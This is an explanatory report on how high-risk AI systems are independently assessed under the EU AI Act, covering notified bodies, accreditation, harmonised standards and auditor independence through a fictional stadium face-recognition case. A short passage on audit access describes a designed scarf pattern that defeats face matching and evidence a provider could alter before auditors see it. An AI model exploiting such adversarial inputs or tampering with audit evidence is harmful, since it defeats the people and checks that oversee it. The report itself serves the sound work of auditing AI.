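# Methods for independent evaluation and conformity testing of high-risk AI systems

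## What a conformity assessment of an AI system consists of

Conformity assessment shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Manufacturers, laboratories and inspectors use it for toasters, lifts and medical devices. Several jurisdictions now also require it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Union does so in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

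Most of the vocabulary is older than the AI laws and comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Under the standard's definition, an assessment that shows a lift does not meet the requirements is still a conformity assessment. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the term more narrowly, limiting it to the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

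### Object, requirement, evidence, decision

Every assessment has these four parts, and each is worth asking about when a company announces that its AI has been assessed.

The object of a conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include data, designs, claims, persons and whole organisations as well as products, so an assessment of a company's "AI" might concern the software, the data behind it or how the company runs its development team.

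A requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. It can be detailed (the casing of the toaster must stay below a certain temperature) or general (the toaster must be safe). A general requirement leaves more to the judgment of the assessor, the person or body that carries out the assessment. Requirements for AI are hard to state. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) is a working draft for people who design assessment schemes, which are the rules that set what to assess, against which requirements, by which methods and by whom. It lists 25 properties of AI systems that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability. Some early readers objected that evaluating a system against all of them would be nearly impossible. The drafters replied that a scheme would probably pick only a few. They also expected to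 drop any property that nobody could describe in a measurable way, since without a stated requirement there is nothing to assess. This is sensible, but it means that a certificate covers only properties that somebody could define, which may not be the ones that matter most to the people affected. ISO/IEC (2026) released a later draft under the same title for public comment until 3 November 2026.

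*Conformity Assessment* (2024), an introduction by Luxembourg's standards and accreditation institute, ILNAS, divides evidence gathering into two steps, selection and determination. In selection, the assessor plans what to examine and, if the whole object is too large, takes a sample, such as ten toasters from a production line. In determination, the assessor carries out the examination.

A reviewer then examines the evidence and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. A refusal can therefore mean that the product fails the requirements, or only that the evidence is insufficient. A positive decision leads to a statement of conformity, which ISO/IEC says gives no legal guarantee by itself. If the object changes over time, the assessor may have to repeat the earlier steps at intervals, a process called surveillance, to keep the statement valid.

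### Who assesses, and by what means

A toaster manufacturer that tests its own toasters and signs a declaration carries out a self-assessment, or first-party assessment. A supermarket chain that tests a batch before placing a large order carries out a second-party assessment, as a customer. An independent assessment is carried out by a third party, such as a laboratory that neither makes the toasters nor wants to use them. An internal audit that the manufacturer controls still counts as first-party under ISO/IEC standards, even if a paid consultant runs it.

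ILNAS sees two situations in which self-assessment can be sufficient: simple, low-risk products, and new, complex products that the manufacturer understands better than any outside body. Many AI systems plausibly belong in the second group, for which ILNAS adds the condition that the manufacturer have an accredited in-house department independent of sales, design and production. In general, ILNAS prefers independent assessment because the market trusts it more, but it has some stake in the question because Luxembourg's accreditation body is part of it. The AI Act uses both self-assessment, which it calls internal control, and independent assessment, depending on the system.

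Assessors can gather evidence in several ways. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might run a toaster for ten minutes and record the temperature of its casing. Inspection is an examination that can rest on professional judgement. A lift inspector, for example, examines the cables, doors and design drawings to decide whether the installation is sound. A management-system audit assesses an organisation. An auditor at the toaster factory would read its procedures and check a few real cases to see whether staff followed them, such as whether a customer's report of burn damage reached someone who could stop sales. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) contains the rules for auditors who do this work at organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

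Certification is the written assurance that an independent body gives at the end of the process, after the evidence has been gathered, for example that a model of toaster meets the electrical safety standard. The body may certify a product or a management system, and readers of certificates easily confuse the two.

The people drafting the guide to AI assessment schemes disagreed about how certifying an AI system should relate to certifying the management system of the organisation behind it. Some thought that doing both together gave the strongest assurance. Others pointed out that many product schemes already include a review of the management system, so a new label for the combination would only confuse the market. A third group did not want to rely on management systems at all, because the organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and these may fall short of what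 other people would accept. This last objection seems hard to answer, because a company can follow its procedures, hold a valid certificate for them, and still sell a system that performs badly.

Assessors are also checked. In a process called accreditation, a national accreditation body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial for a given kind of assessment. Accreditation does not vouch for the assessor's customers or the quality of their products. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, reviews existing assessment practice and looks for gaps in how it covers AI. It arranges the standards in five levels. Level 5 contains the requirements on the object being assessed. Level 4 contains the requirements on assessors in a particular sector or product category, and level 3 contains the general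 requirements on assessors. Level 2 covers the activities, such as testing and certification, for which an assessor has to prove its competence. Level 1 contains the requirements on the accreditation bodies that check this proof.

CEN-CENELEC identify the existing standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services as the preferred standard for independent assessment of high-risk AI systems. They worked from the February 2024 text of the AI Act, before its final publication, so their review is a better guide to assessment practice than to the current law.

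### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to special requirements because it could affect health, safety or rights. The equivalent term in South Korean law is "high-impact". Under the AI Act, a system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

One route, through product safety, applies when an AI system is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws already require an independent assessment, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Typical cases are machinery, toys and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding functions that only add convenience or improve performance.

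The other way runs through a list of sensitive uses. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a short summary of that list, gives eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk, and some of those can avoid the classification if the provider concludes in its own documented assessment that an exemption applies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026), the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

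The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. One organisation can be both, such as a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under a particular EU law. Designation is a legal appointment and is distinct from accreditation, which is a finding about competence.

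### The stadium example

The example from here on is a fictional system. A private company runs a 40,000-seat stadium and keeps a list of 300 people it has banned for violence or theft. It buys a system that compares visitors' faces with that list.

Cameras on the walls and ceilings of the concourse, behind the turnstiles, film everyone who walks past. Software finds the faces in the video. A model turns each face into a series of numbers (a template) and compares it with the templates of the 300 banned people. A software company trained the model on a large collection of photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches the threshold, an alert appears in the control room. The threshold is 0.80 on delivery, and the stadium company can change it. A human operator in the control room sees the camera picture beside the photograph from the list and decides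 whether to send a steward. The system logs the time, camera, software version, score, threshold and operator's decision. The software company is the provider, and the stadium company is the deployer.

The system is high-risk because it performs remote biometric identification, and this classification depends partly on where the cameras are. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions for remote biometric identification. The system's purpose must be to identify people, it must do so without their active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with a reference database. A camera at the gate would fail the second condition. The Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, excludes a face-recognition check at a stadium entrance, since visitors have to step in front of it to get in, but includes cameras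 in the stadium's walls or ceilings that serve to identify offenders after an incident. Like those cameras, the fictional ones scan people who are only walking by, although they do so live.

The company set the bans itself. The Act prohibits most live remote identification in public places for law enforcement, including work done on behalf of the police. It classifies the same technique as high-risk for other purposes but does not prohibit it.

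An assessor could find that the system meets every requirement of the EU AI Act, and the stadium company might still have no legal right to use it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in *Annex III*, covers biometric systems only as far as other EU or national law permits their use, and the European Commission stresses that high-risk status does not settle whether a use is permitted. Data-protection law treats biometric data as a special category of personal data, so the company needs a justification under that law for scanning 40,000 faces to find a handful.

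### Why AI is harder to assess than a lift or a toaster

The AI Act's assessment procedure derives largely from the regulation of product testing, as Tim McGarr of the certification company BSI told a conference panel (ICAEW, *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments*, 2025). In one common EU procedure for products, a notified body examines a specimen, and the manufacturer must then ensure that the rest of its production matches it. This suits toasters, which are much alike and do not change after they are sold. Lifts vary more, but an inspector can load one, run it and look at the brake.

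This approach is already hard to apply to ordinary software. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the older EU medical device rules expected manufacturers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively. An assessor can instead examine whether the manufacturer uses state-of-the-art processes to develop the software and monitor it after sale. The newer rules do not require a quality system assessment, but CEN-CENELEC know of no manufacturer of software devices that chooses a route without one. This is good evidence that the industry considers assessing processes workable, but weaker evidence that doing so catches faulty software, which the review does not measure.

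One further difficulty with AI is that outputs vary between runs. Many systems that generate text choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The stadium's model would give the same score to the same picture every time, but it never gets the same picture twice because visitors turn, the light changes and scarves get in the way. One correct alert is therefore very little evidence that the system works, and an assessor needs many trials and some idea of how many errors are acceptable.

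Unlike a lift's behaviour, an AI system's behaviour also depends on the data used to train it. A face recognition model learns from training photographs how to tell two faces apart, rather than following a rule written by an engineer. Reading the program code therefore will not reveal that those photographs contained few elderly people or few people with dark skin. One of the European Commission's reasons for classing remote identification as high-risk is that inaccurate results can have discriminatory effects on grounds such as age, ethnicity, sex or disability.

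If the software company delivers a new version of the model each month, a test from January no longer describes the product in use by March. Some systems also continue to learn in use, which the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows. The Act deals with changes through the concept of a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore plan some changes in advance and have the assessment cover them. Whether a given monthly update stays within the plan is a matter of judgement, which the provider makes in the first instance.

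The last difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system being assessed. The ISO/IEC working draft calls for an unambiguous identification of the AI system, including its intended use, its inputs and outputs, the components under assessment and the stage of its life cycle. This can be difficult even in principle for general-purpose tools. William Dunning, a lawyer on the same ICAEW panel, gave the example of a business that uses ChatGPT to sort CVs. He was unsure whether the chatbot would then fall under all the high-risk requirements, and who would be responsible. The Commission's draft guidelines partly answer the question for systems with several parts. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads them as treating components that work together and materially influence a decision as one system, so a provider cannot escape the rules by splitting up its product, although there seems to be some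 room to leave out purely preparatory functions.

In the stadium, the cameras may come from one manufacturer and the model from another, while the stadium company supplies the photographs of banned persons, sets the threshold and trains the control room staff. An assessor who tests only the model can use sharp portraits and get excellent results. Those results may not hold in the stadium, where visitors walk through a dim concourse past a camera four metres up and the photograph on the list may be ten years old.

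## Who carries out the assessment and what they may examine

Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines whether anyone outside the software company has to examine the stadium system, based on why the system counts as high-risk.

For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including ranking job applicants, credit scoring and exam grading, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part. Annex VI sets out this procedure, called internal control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must verify that its quality management system (its documented procedures for developing, testing, monitoring and correcting its AI) meets the Act's requirements. It must also verify that its technical documentation, which describes the system, its data, its tests and its risk controls, shows that the software meets them too. It must also check that it developed the software,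 and monitors it after sale, in the way the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity.

The legislators explained in the Act's recitals that they limited the role of professional certifiers at first because certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. This reason concerns the supply of experienced assessors rather than the size of the danger. The Commission can later extend independent assessment to the other listed uses.

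Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers need a notified body unless they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Common specifications are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt itself. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the two organisations approved the first such standard, on quality management, in June 2026. That standard does not cover every requirement for the stadium system, so on that basis alone the software company needs a notified body. Once a full set exists, the company can apply it and choose to assess itself, so finishing the standards will probably reduce outside assessments. If the customer were a police force, a public market surveillance authority would replace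 the notified body.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, goes through the assessment procedure already required by the laws for those products, with additions from the AI Act.

These requirements are not yet binding. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, the reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. A software company that sells its first stadium system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without any assessment, at least until one of its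 monthly updates changes the design significantly. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

### What a notified body examines under Annex VII

The software company chooses a notified body and applies to it. The application contains the company's quality management system documents, a list of the AI systems they cover, the technical documentation for each system, and a declaration that the company has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The declaration prevents the company from applying to two bodies at the same time and keeping the more favourable result, but the company can still choose a lenient body.

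The notified body then audits the quality management system. For the stadium system, an auditor would ask who approves each month's new version of the model, which tests it must pass, and what happens when a visitor complains that a steward stopped the wrong person. If the procedures meet the Act's requirements, the notified body approves them, and the company must report any changes it plans to make to them.

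Smaller companies may submit parts of the technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. An assessor may therefore begin with less documentation for a start-up than for a large company, although it can ask for more evidence.

While examining the file, the notified body has a right to full access to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as it needs them for its work. The provider can grant this access remotely. For the stadium system, an assessor could then count how many elderly people, or people with dark skin, appear in the training photographs.

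The main evidence on performance is normally the provider's own test results. If the provider tested its model only on sharp portraits, the notified body can require it to test the model on footage from a dim concourse as well. If the notified body is still not satisfied, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Annex VII does not define "adequate", so two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether the portraits were enough.

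The notified body may access the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, found them insufficient, and submitted a request with reasons. Trade-secret law still applies. The training photographs are therefore easier to obtain than the model, which makes commercial sense because a copy of the parameters is more or less a copy of the product.

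If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which is valid for up to four years for uses listed in Annex III and up to five for regulated products. The body can renew the certificate after a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must explain why. When the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

After that, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still follows the approved procedures. It may visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, and it may test the system again. The notified body largely decides how often to do so.

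These powers all apply to the software company. Annex VII does not give the notified body a right to enter the stadium, where the operator may have lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 or put an untrained temporary worker in the control room. The notified body learns about such things mainly through the software company's monitoring after sale, which is part of the quality management system. An assessor could still insist on a realistic test without visiting the stadium, but would have to know enough about stadiums to ask for one.

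### AI inside regulated products

EU product laws build their assessment procedures from eight standard modules, which differ in how much of the work a manufacturer may do itself. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, matched these modules to the product categories covered by the Act. The four researchers work for the German accreditation body, which has some institutional interest in outside assessment, but the matching is based on the text of the laws.

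Annex VII largely mirrors a module in which the full quality system is audited and the design is examined. Jacobs and colleagues found this module in only two of the product laws, those on lifts and cableways. Many other laws let manufacturers choose procedures that don't include an audit of the quality system.

Suppose a toy car uses AI to brake before it hits a child's foot, and the manufacturer chooses the procedure in which a notified body examines only a specimen. The original AI Act added a review of the AI's technical documentation and, if necessary, tests, but it did not require anyone to check what the manufacturer would do if a software update made the car brake later. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single examination inconclusive for systems that continue to learn or whose workings nobody can inspect, because so much depends on how the company handles changes and surprises. This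 seems right for such systems, but it is less obvious for a small model that never changes after sale.

The Commission's first draft of the 2026 amendment would have added the missing audit but removed the AI Act's own provisions on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only replace one gap with another. Where a product law relied entirely on quality assurance, a manufacturer could then have passed the assessment without anyone testing its AI.

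The adopted text avoids both problems. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and subsequent periodic audits, and it keeps the rules on tests and on access to data and the model. The amendment therefore gives Jacobs and colleagues what they asked for on the main complaint.

The amendment does much less about the other complaint from Jacobs and colleagues, that some products never reach this stage because the law covering them requires no independent assessment. These include most custom-made medical devices, even those in the highest risk class. They give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis on which a patient's life depends. Even after the amendment, such software can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so its provider does not have to assess itself against them either.

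Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Before the amendment, lawyers could argue about whether AI in such a product was high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues thought it was, and the new wording supports them. It expressly allows manufacturers of high-risk products to keep skipping the notified body, provided they also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements for the system. It is unclear who would then audit the quality management system, because Annex VII gives that job to a notified body.

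The amendment moved machinery out of this arrangement and into a group of products whose AI requirements will appear only in sectoral law. The Commission must write those requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, but the amendment does not list Article 43 or Annex VII among the provisions to copy. The machinery rules will therefore determine whether an outside body audits a robot manufacturer's quality system. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act, which can include the rules on quality management.

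Nothing has changed for hiring software and the other uses under internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, and Annex VI contains no equivalent of the periodic audits.

### Accreditation and designation

A company that wants to become a notified body usually proves its competence through accreditation. Different standards apply to different kinds of work.

| Standard | Kind of body | What the body is competent to judge |
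|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier of products, processes and services | Whether a product meets its requirements, including the documentation behind it |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier of management systems | Whether an organisation's procedures are sound and its staff follow them |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifier of AI management systems | The same, with additional rules for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Whether a particular item or installation is sound, partly by professional judgement |
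| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Measured properties, such as how often a model confuses two faces |

The association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII, though this preference is not legally binding. It argues, and Jacobs and colleagues agree, that Annex VII requires the assessor to examine the technical documentation as well as audit a management system, and that examining the documentation is product certification.

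A body with only ISO/IEC 17021-1 accreditation could establish that the software company reviews every new model before release, but it would lack proven competence to judge whether the model recognises faces well. Where product laws rely on quality assurance alone, the accreditation bodies often accept ISO/IEC 17021-1 but add a requirement for product knowledge. An ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory could measure the model's error rate without being competent to certify the company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 concerns certificates for an organisation's AI management, which are not Annex VII certificates for a product, although the mention of AI in the standard's title makes this easy to misread.

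The German testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for AI biometric systems under the AI Act, which the company called a first. The accreditation covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical or behavioural traits). The announcement describes DEKRA as both a certification body and a laboratory, which are different roles under the standards above. It does not name the standard used for the accreditation or say that any member state has designated DEKRA as a notified body.

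The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that define what a designated body may assess. For the stadium system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and presumably the one for AI that processes images and video. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and on how to designate them, according to a document on IPEX, a platform on which EU parliaments exchange information.

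It is unclear whether any member state had designated a body under the Act by December 2026. Before the amendment became law, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not begin until early 2027. This would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical devices that contain high-risk AI, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but they also know from the last reform of medical device law how long designation takes.

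For AI in regulated products, the amendment temporarily allows notified bodies under the existing product laws to assess the AI as well, provided that an earlier check of their independence and competence covered the relevant points. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about half a year before the product rules apply. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying, so it could be unclear whether a body whose application is still pending in the spring of 2028 may continue to assess AI.

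Stand-alone biometric systems have no such transitional arrangement, and their rules apply eight months earlier. If there is neither a designated body nor a full set of standards by December 2027, the provider of a new stadium system will have no ordinary way to sell it in the EU.

Commercial schemes do not fill this gap. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British certifier BSI now offers an assurance scheme for high-risk biometrics. A customer may find such an assessment useful, but it does not replace the notified-body assessment that Article 43 requires.

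### When the AI Office is responsible

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both, with several exceptions, including critical infrastructure and regulated products. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

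If such a system is high-risk and needs an independent assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment too. This will be rare in the first group, because the exceptions exclude AI in products and, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body. An example would be an emotion recognition tool that a large AI developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

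The Commission must entrust the tests to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, so the AI Office does not have to run them. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the notified body does poor work. The provider still pays the notified body directly but, unlike in the ordinary procedure, cannot choose it.

### The dispute over independence

Under the Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, may not help to develop or market the systems it assesses, and may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. But its income comes from providers, and a provider that finds it too strict can take its next product elsewhere, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Jacobs and colleagues note that several legal scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessment to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. Failures by some notified bodies for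 medical devices give this concern a practical basis.

Still, there is a reasonable case for paid private assessors. The provider profits from the system, so it seems fair that the provider rather than the taxpayer should pay for checking it. Private companies can hire specialists when demand grows, whereas some member states were late even in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. A lenient assessor also risks losing its accreditation and its designation by the member state. For most uses in Annex III, the actual alternative is internal control, where the provider employs the assessor.

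Perhaps the strongest argument against the present arrangement is that the provider could pay for the assessment without also choosing the assessor. If a public authority picked the assessor, as the Commission does under Article 75, the provider could pay the same fee but could not reward leniency with repeat business. The assessor would still depend on the authority's goodwill, but that seems the smaller problem.

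Even an honest assessor may have too little access to a system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send inputs and observe outputs will miss faults. Access to the model's parameters lets an auditor search for weaknesses directly, and access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results helps the auditor decide where to look.

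By this measure, Annex VII gives assessors broad access to documents and data but little access to the model. This may be tolerable for the stadium system, because an assessor with enough realistic footage can measure the error rate without examining the model's internals. It is a bigger handicap when assessors are looking for rare or deliberate failures. For example, someone might design a scarf pattern that stops the system from matching the wearer to anyone on the list. Such patterns are much easier to find with the model's parameters than by trial and error.

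Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, accept this argument and add that even full access is not enough if the provider could have altered what the assessor sees. They propose that an auditor give separate grades from 0 to 3 for the assessor, the technical means and the evidence, rather than simply calling an audit independent or not.

| Grade | Assessor | Technical means | Evidence |
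|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | Same AI model and tools as the system under review | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the provider pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later alterations |
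| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records with technical protection against fabrication from the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor who relies on the provider's AI model and on the system's own account would get a 0.

The column on technical means is the least familiar, and it matters because assessors have begun to use AI themselves. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, a report from a regulatory conference in Barcelona, describes a panel on how notified bodies and manufacturers use it. Suppose an assessor of the stadium system uses AI from the same model family as the system to decide which test photographs show the same person. If both mistake two brothers for the same person, the error will not show up in the results.

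Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how often two reviewers miss the same fault. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, both miss 1% of faults if their misses are uncorrelated and 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. They cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both reviewers miss almost 5% of faults. The experiment tested judges of AI-generated text, however, and its result may not apply to audits.

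Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare whole audits in a numerical model, counting how often an audit finds and reports a fault of the kind it is worst at finding. An outside firm that uses the provider's own model family does so in 8.9% of cases, and an internal team with different technology and well-protected records does so in 51.6%. This gives little reason to worry less about who pays, because the model assumes how often each assessor reports the faults it finds. It sets the rate at 60% for an internal team, 90% for a firm paid by the provider, and 100% for an assessor whom someone else appoints and pays. Nobody measured these rates, and the dispute over paid assessors is about exactly these differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that the results are not evidence about any real system.

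Notified bodies are also hard to place on their scale. The table in their paper lists a notified body as an example of grade 3, alongside regulators and insurers. But a provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which fits their description of grade 2. A notified body that the Commission selects under Article 75 falls between the two grades, since the provider still pays.

The proposal is mainly for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit of the model is enough for a system that only gives a score to a human decision-maker, as in the stadium. Grading the evidence separately would still be useful there. The stadium's log of scores and alerts would get a 1 if the software company could rewrite it, no matter how independent the notified body reading it is.

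Evidence can receive a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that an automated check of 3,413 public web addresses excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of these cases, the download had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out. In the stadium, an authentic log from the three best-lit cameras would contain little information about the rest of the concourse.

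## What the law leaves open and how far standards fill it

A notified body examining the stadium system has to decide whether the system is accurate enough. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Articles 9 to 14 likewise name what a provider must address and mostly leave open how to measure it.

| Article | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
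| 9, risk management | The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Which metrics and thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias | How many people from each group, which measure of bias, and how large a difference is tolerable |
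| 11, technical documentation | The provider must complete a file with prescribed contents, including test reports, before sale | How many tests, and in how much detail |
| 12, logs | The system must record events automatically, with a minimum list of entries for remote biometric identification | For other systems, which events, and how to check that the log is complete |
| 13, transparency | The instructions must state the level of accuracy, the metrics behind it and the known risks | How well a deployer must understand them, and how to test this |
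| 14, human oversight | People must be able to interpret, override and stop the system | How often they must catch its errors, and in what kind of trial |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The level must be appropriate and stay consistent over the system's life | Metric, test data, sample size and acceptance criterion |

In every row, the provider makes the first choice. The software company picks the metric, collects the test footage, decides how many faces to include and sets the acceptance criterion, the limit that separates a pass from a fail. A notified body can reject these choices as inappropriate, but the Act contains no numerical limit it can cite. Under internal control, no outsider has to review the choices before the system is sold.

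The legislators settled a few points. Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance, so the software company may not run its test first and then pick a threshold that the system meets. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it, except in some police and border uses. In the stadium, one operator decides alone whether to send a steward, and an assessor could object to that without measuring anything.

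Article 15 does not specify which metric a company must declare, and the choice of metric alone can change how well a system appears to perform. Suppose each of 40,000 visitors passes one camera once, and the software compares each face with 300 photographs of banned people. That makes 12 million comparisons. If 99.999% of them are correct, the company can truthfully report that figure, but there are still 120 errors, nearly all of them alerts about people who are not on the list. If five banned people turn up and the system finds all five, about 96% of its alerts are false.

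### Why legislators write this way

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, a system the EU calls the New Approach.

The same division makes sense for AI. The AI Act covers software that ranks job applicants, grades exams and finds faces in a crowd, and no single error limit would suit all of them. A limit written into the Act in 2024 might also be too lenient a few years later, and changing it would require amending the Act. The Act instead ties its requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which can advance without an amendment.

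One problem is that results are hard to compare. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without standards every provider has to devise its own way of proving conformity, and every assessor has to judge evidence in a form it may never have seen. If one face recognition company tests on 500 portraits and another on 50,000 frames of concourse footage, both might report 99% accuracy, but the stadium company would learn very little from the two figures.

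The law also becomes dependent on somebody else's timetable. When the standards were late, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules themselves.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The current request for high-risk AI is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a 2023 request. It covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission asked for standards that include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and CEN-CENELEC missed it by a wide margin.

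On accuracy, the Commission's request leaves much of the decision to providers. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels, but should contain metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A standard could therefore fully meet the request and still let the software company choose its own error limit.

CEN-CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then writes the text in working groups of experts appointed by the national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the Act and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote.

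The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it. Organisations with partner or liaison status may also comment. JTC 21 has 17 of them, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The committee revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies normally then hold a formal vote on the final version.

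At that point the document is a European standard, but it has no special legal effect. The Commission first checks it against the Act and the request. Outside consultants often do this work for other laws, but the Commission said it would use its own staff for AI, in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry opened in September 2025. Their checklist requires, among other things, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission "cites" it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the European Parliament or a member state later objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

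These checks have some effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how they fitted together, and the level of detail of their technical requirements. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, as proof of a quality management system under the Act, mainly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses.

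### What the presumption of conformity proves

A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that assessors and authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider still has to comply with the law, but it no longer has to defend its method in detail. If the software company uses a cited standard on logging, the notified body checks whether the company followed it, but does not reassess whether that way of logging satisfies Article 12.

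The European Commission put it more strongly in its reply to the Ombudsman, saying that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". This slightly overstates the effect, since a presumption can be rebutted. If stewards kept stopping the wrong people, an authority could investigate and find that the system broke the law even though it met every standard.

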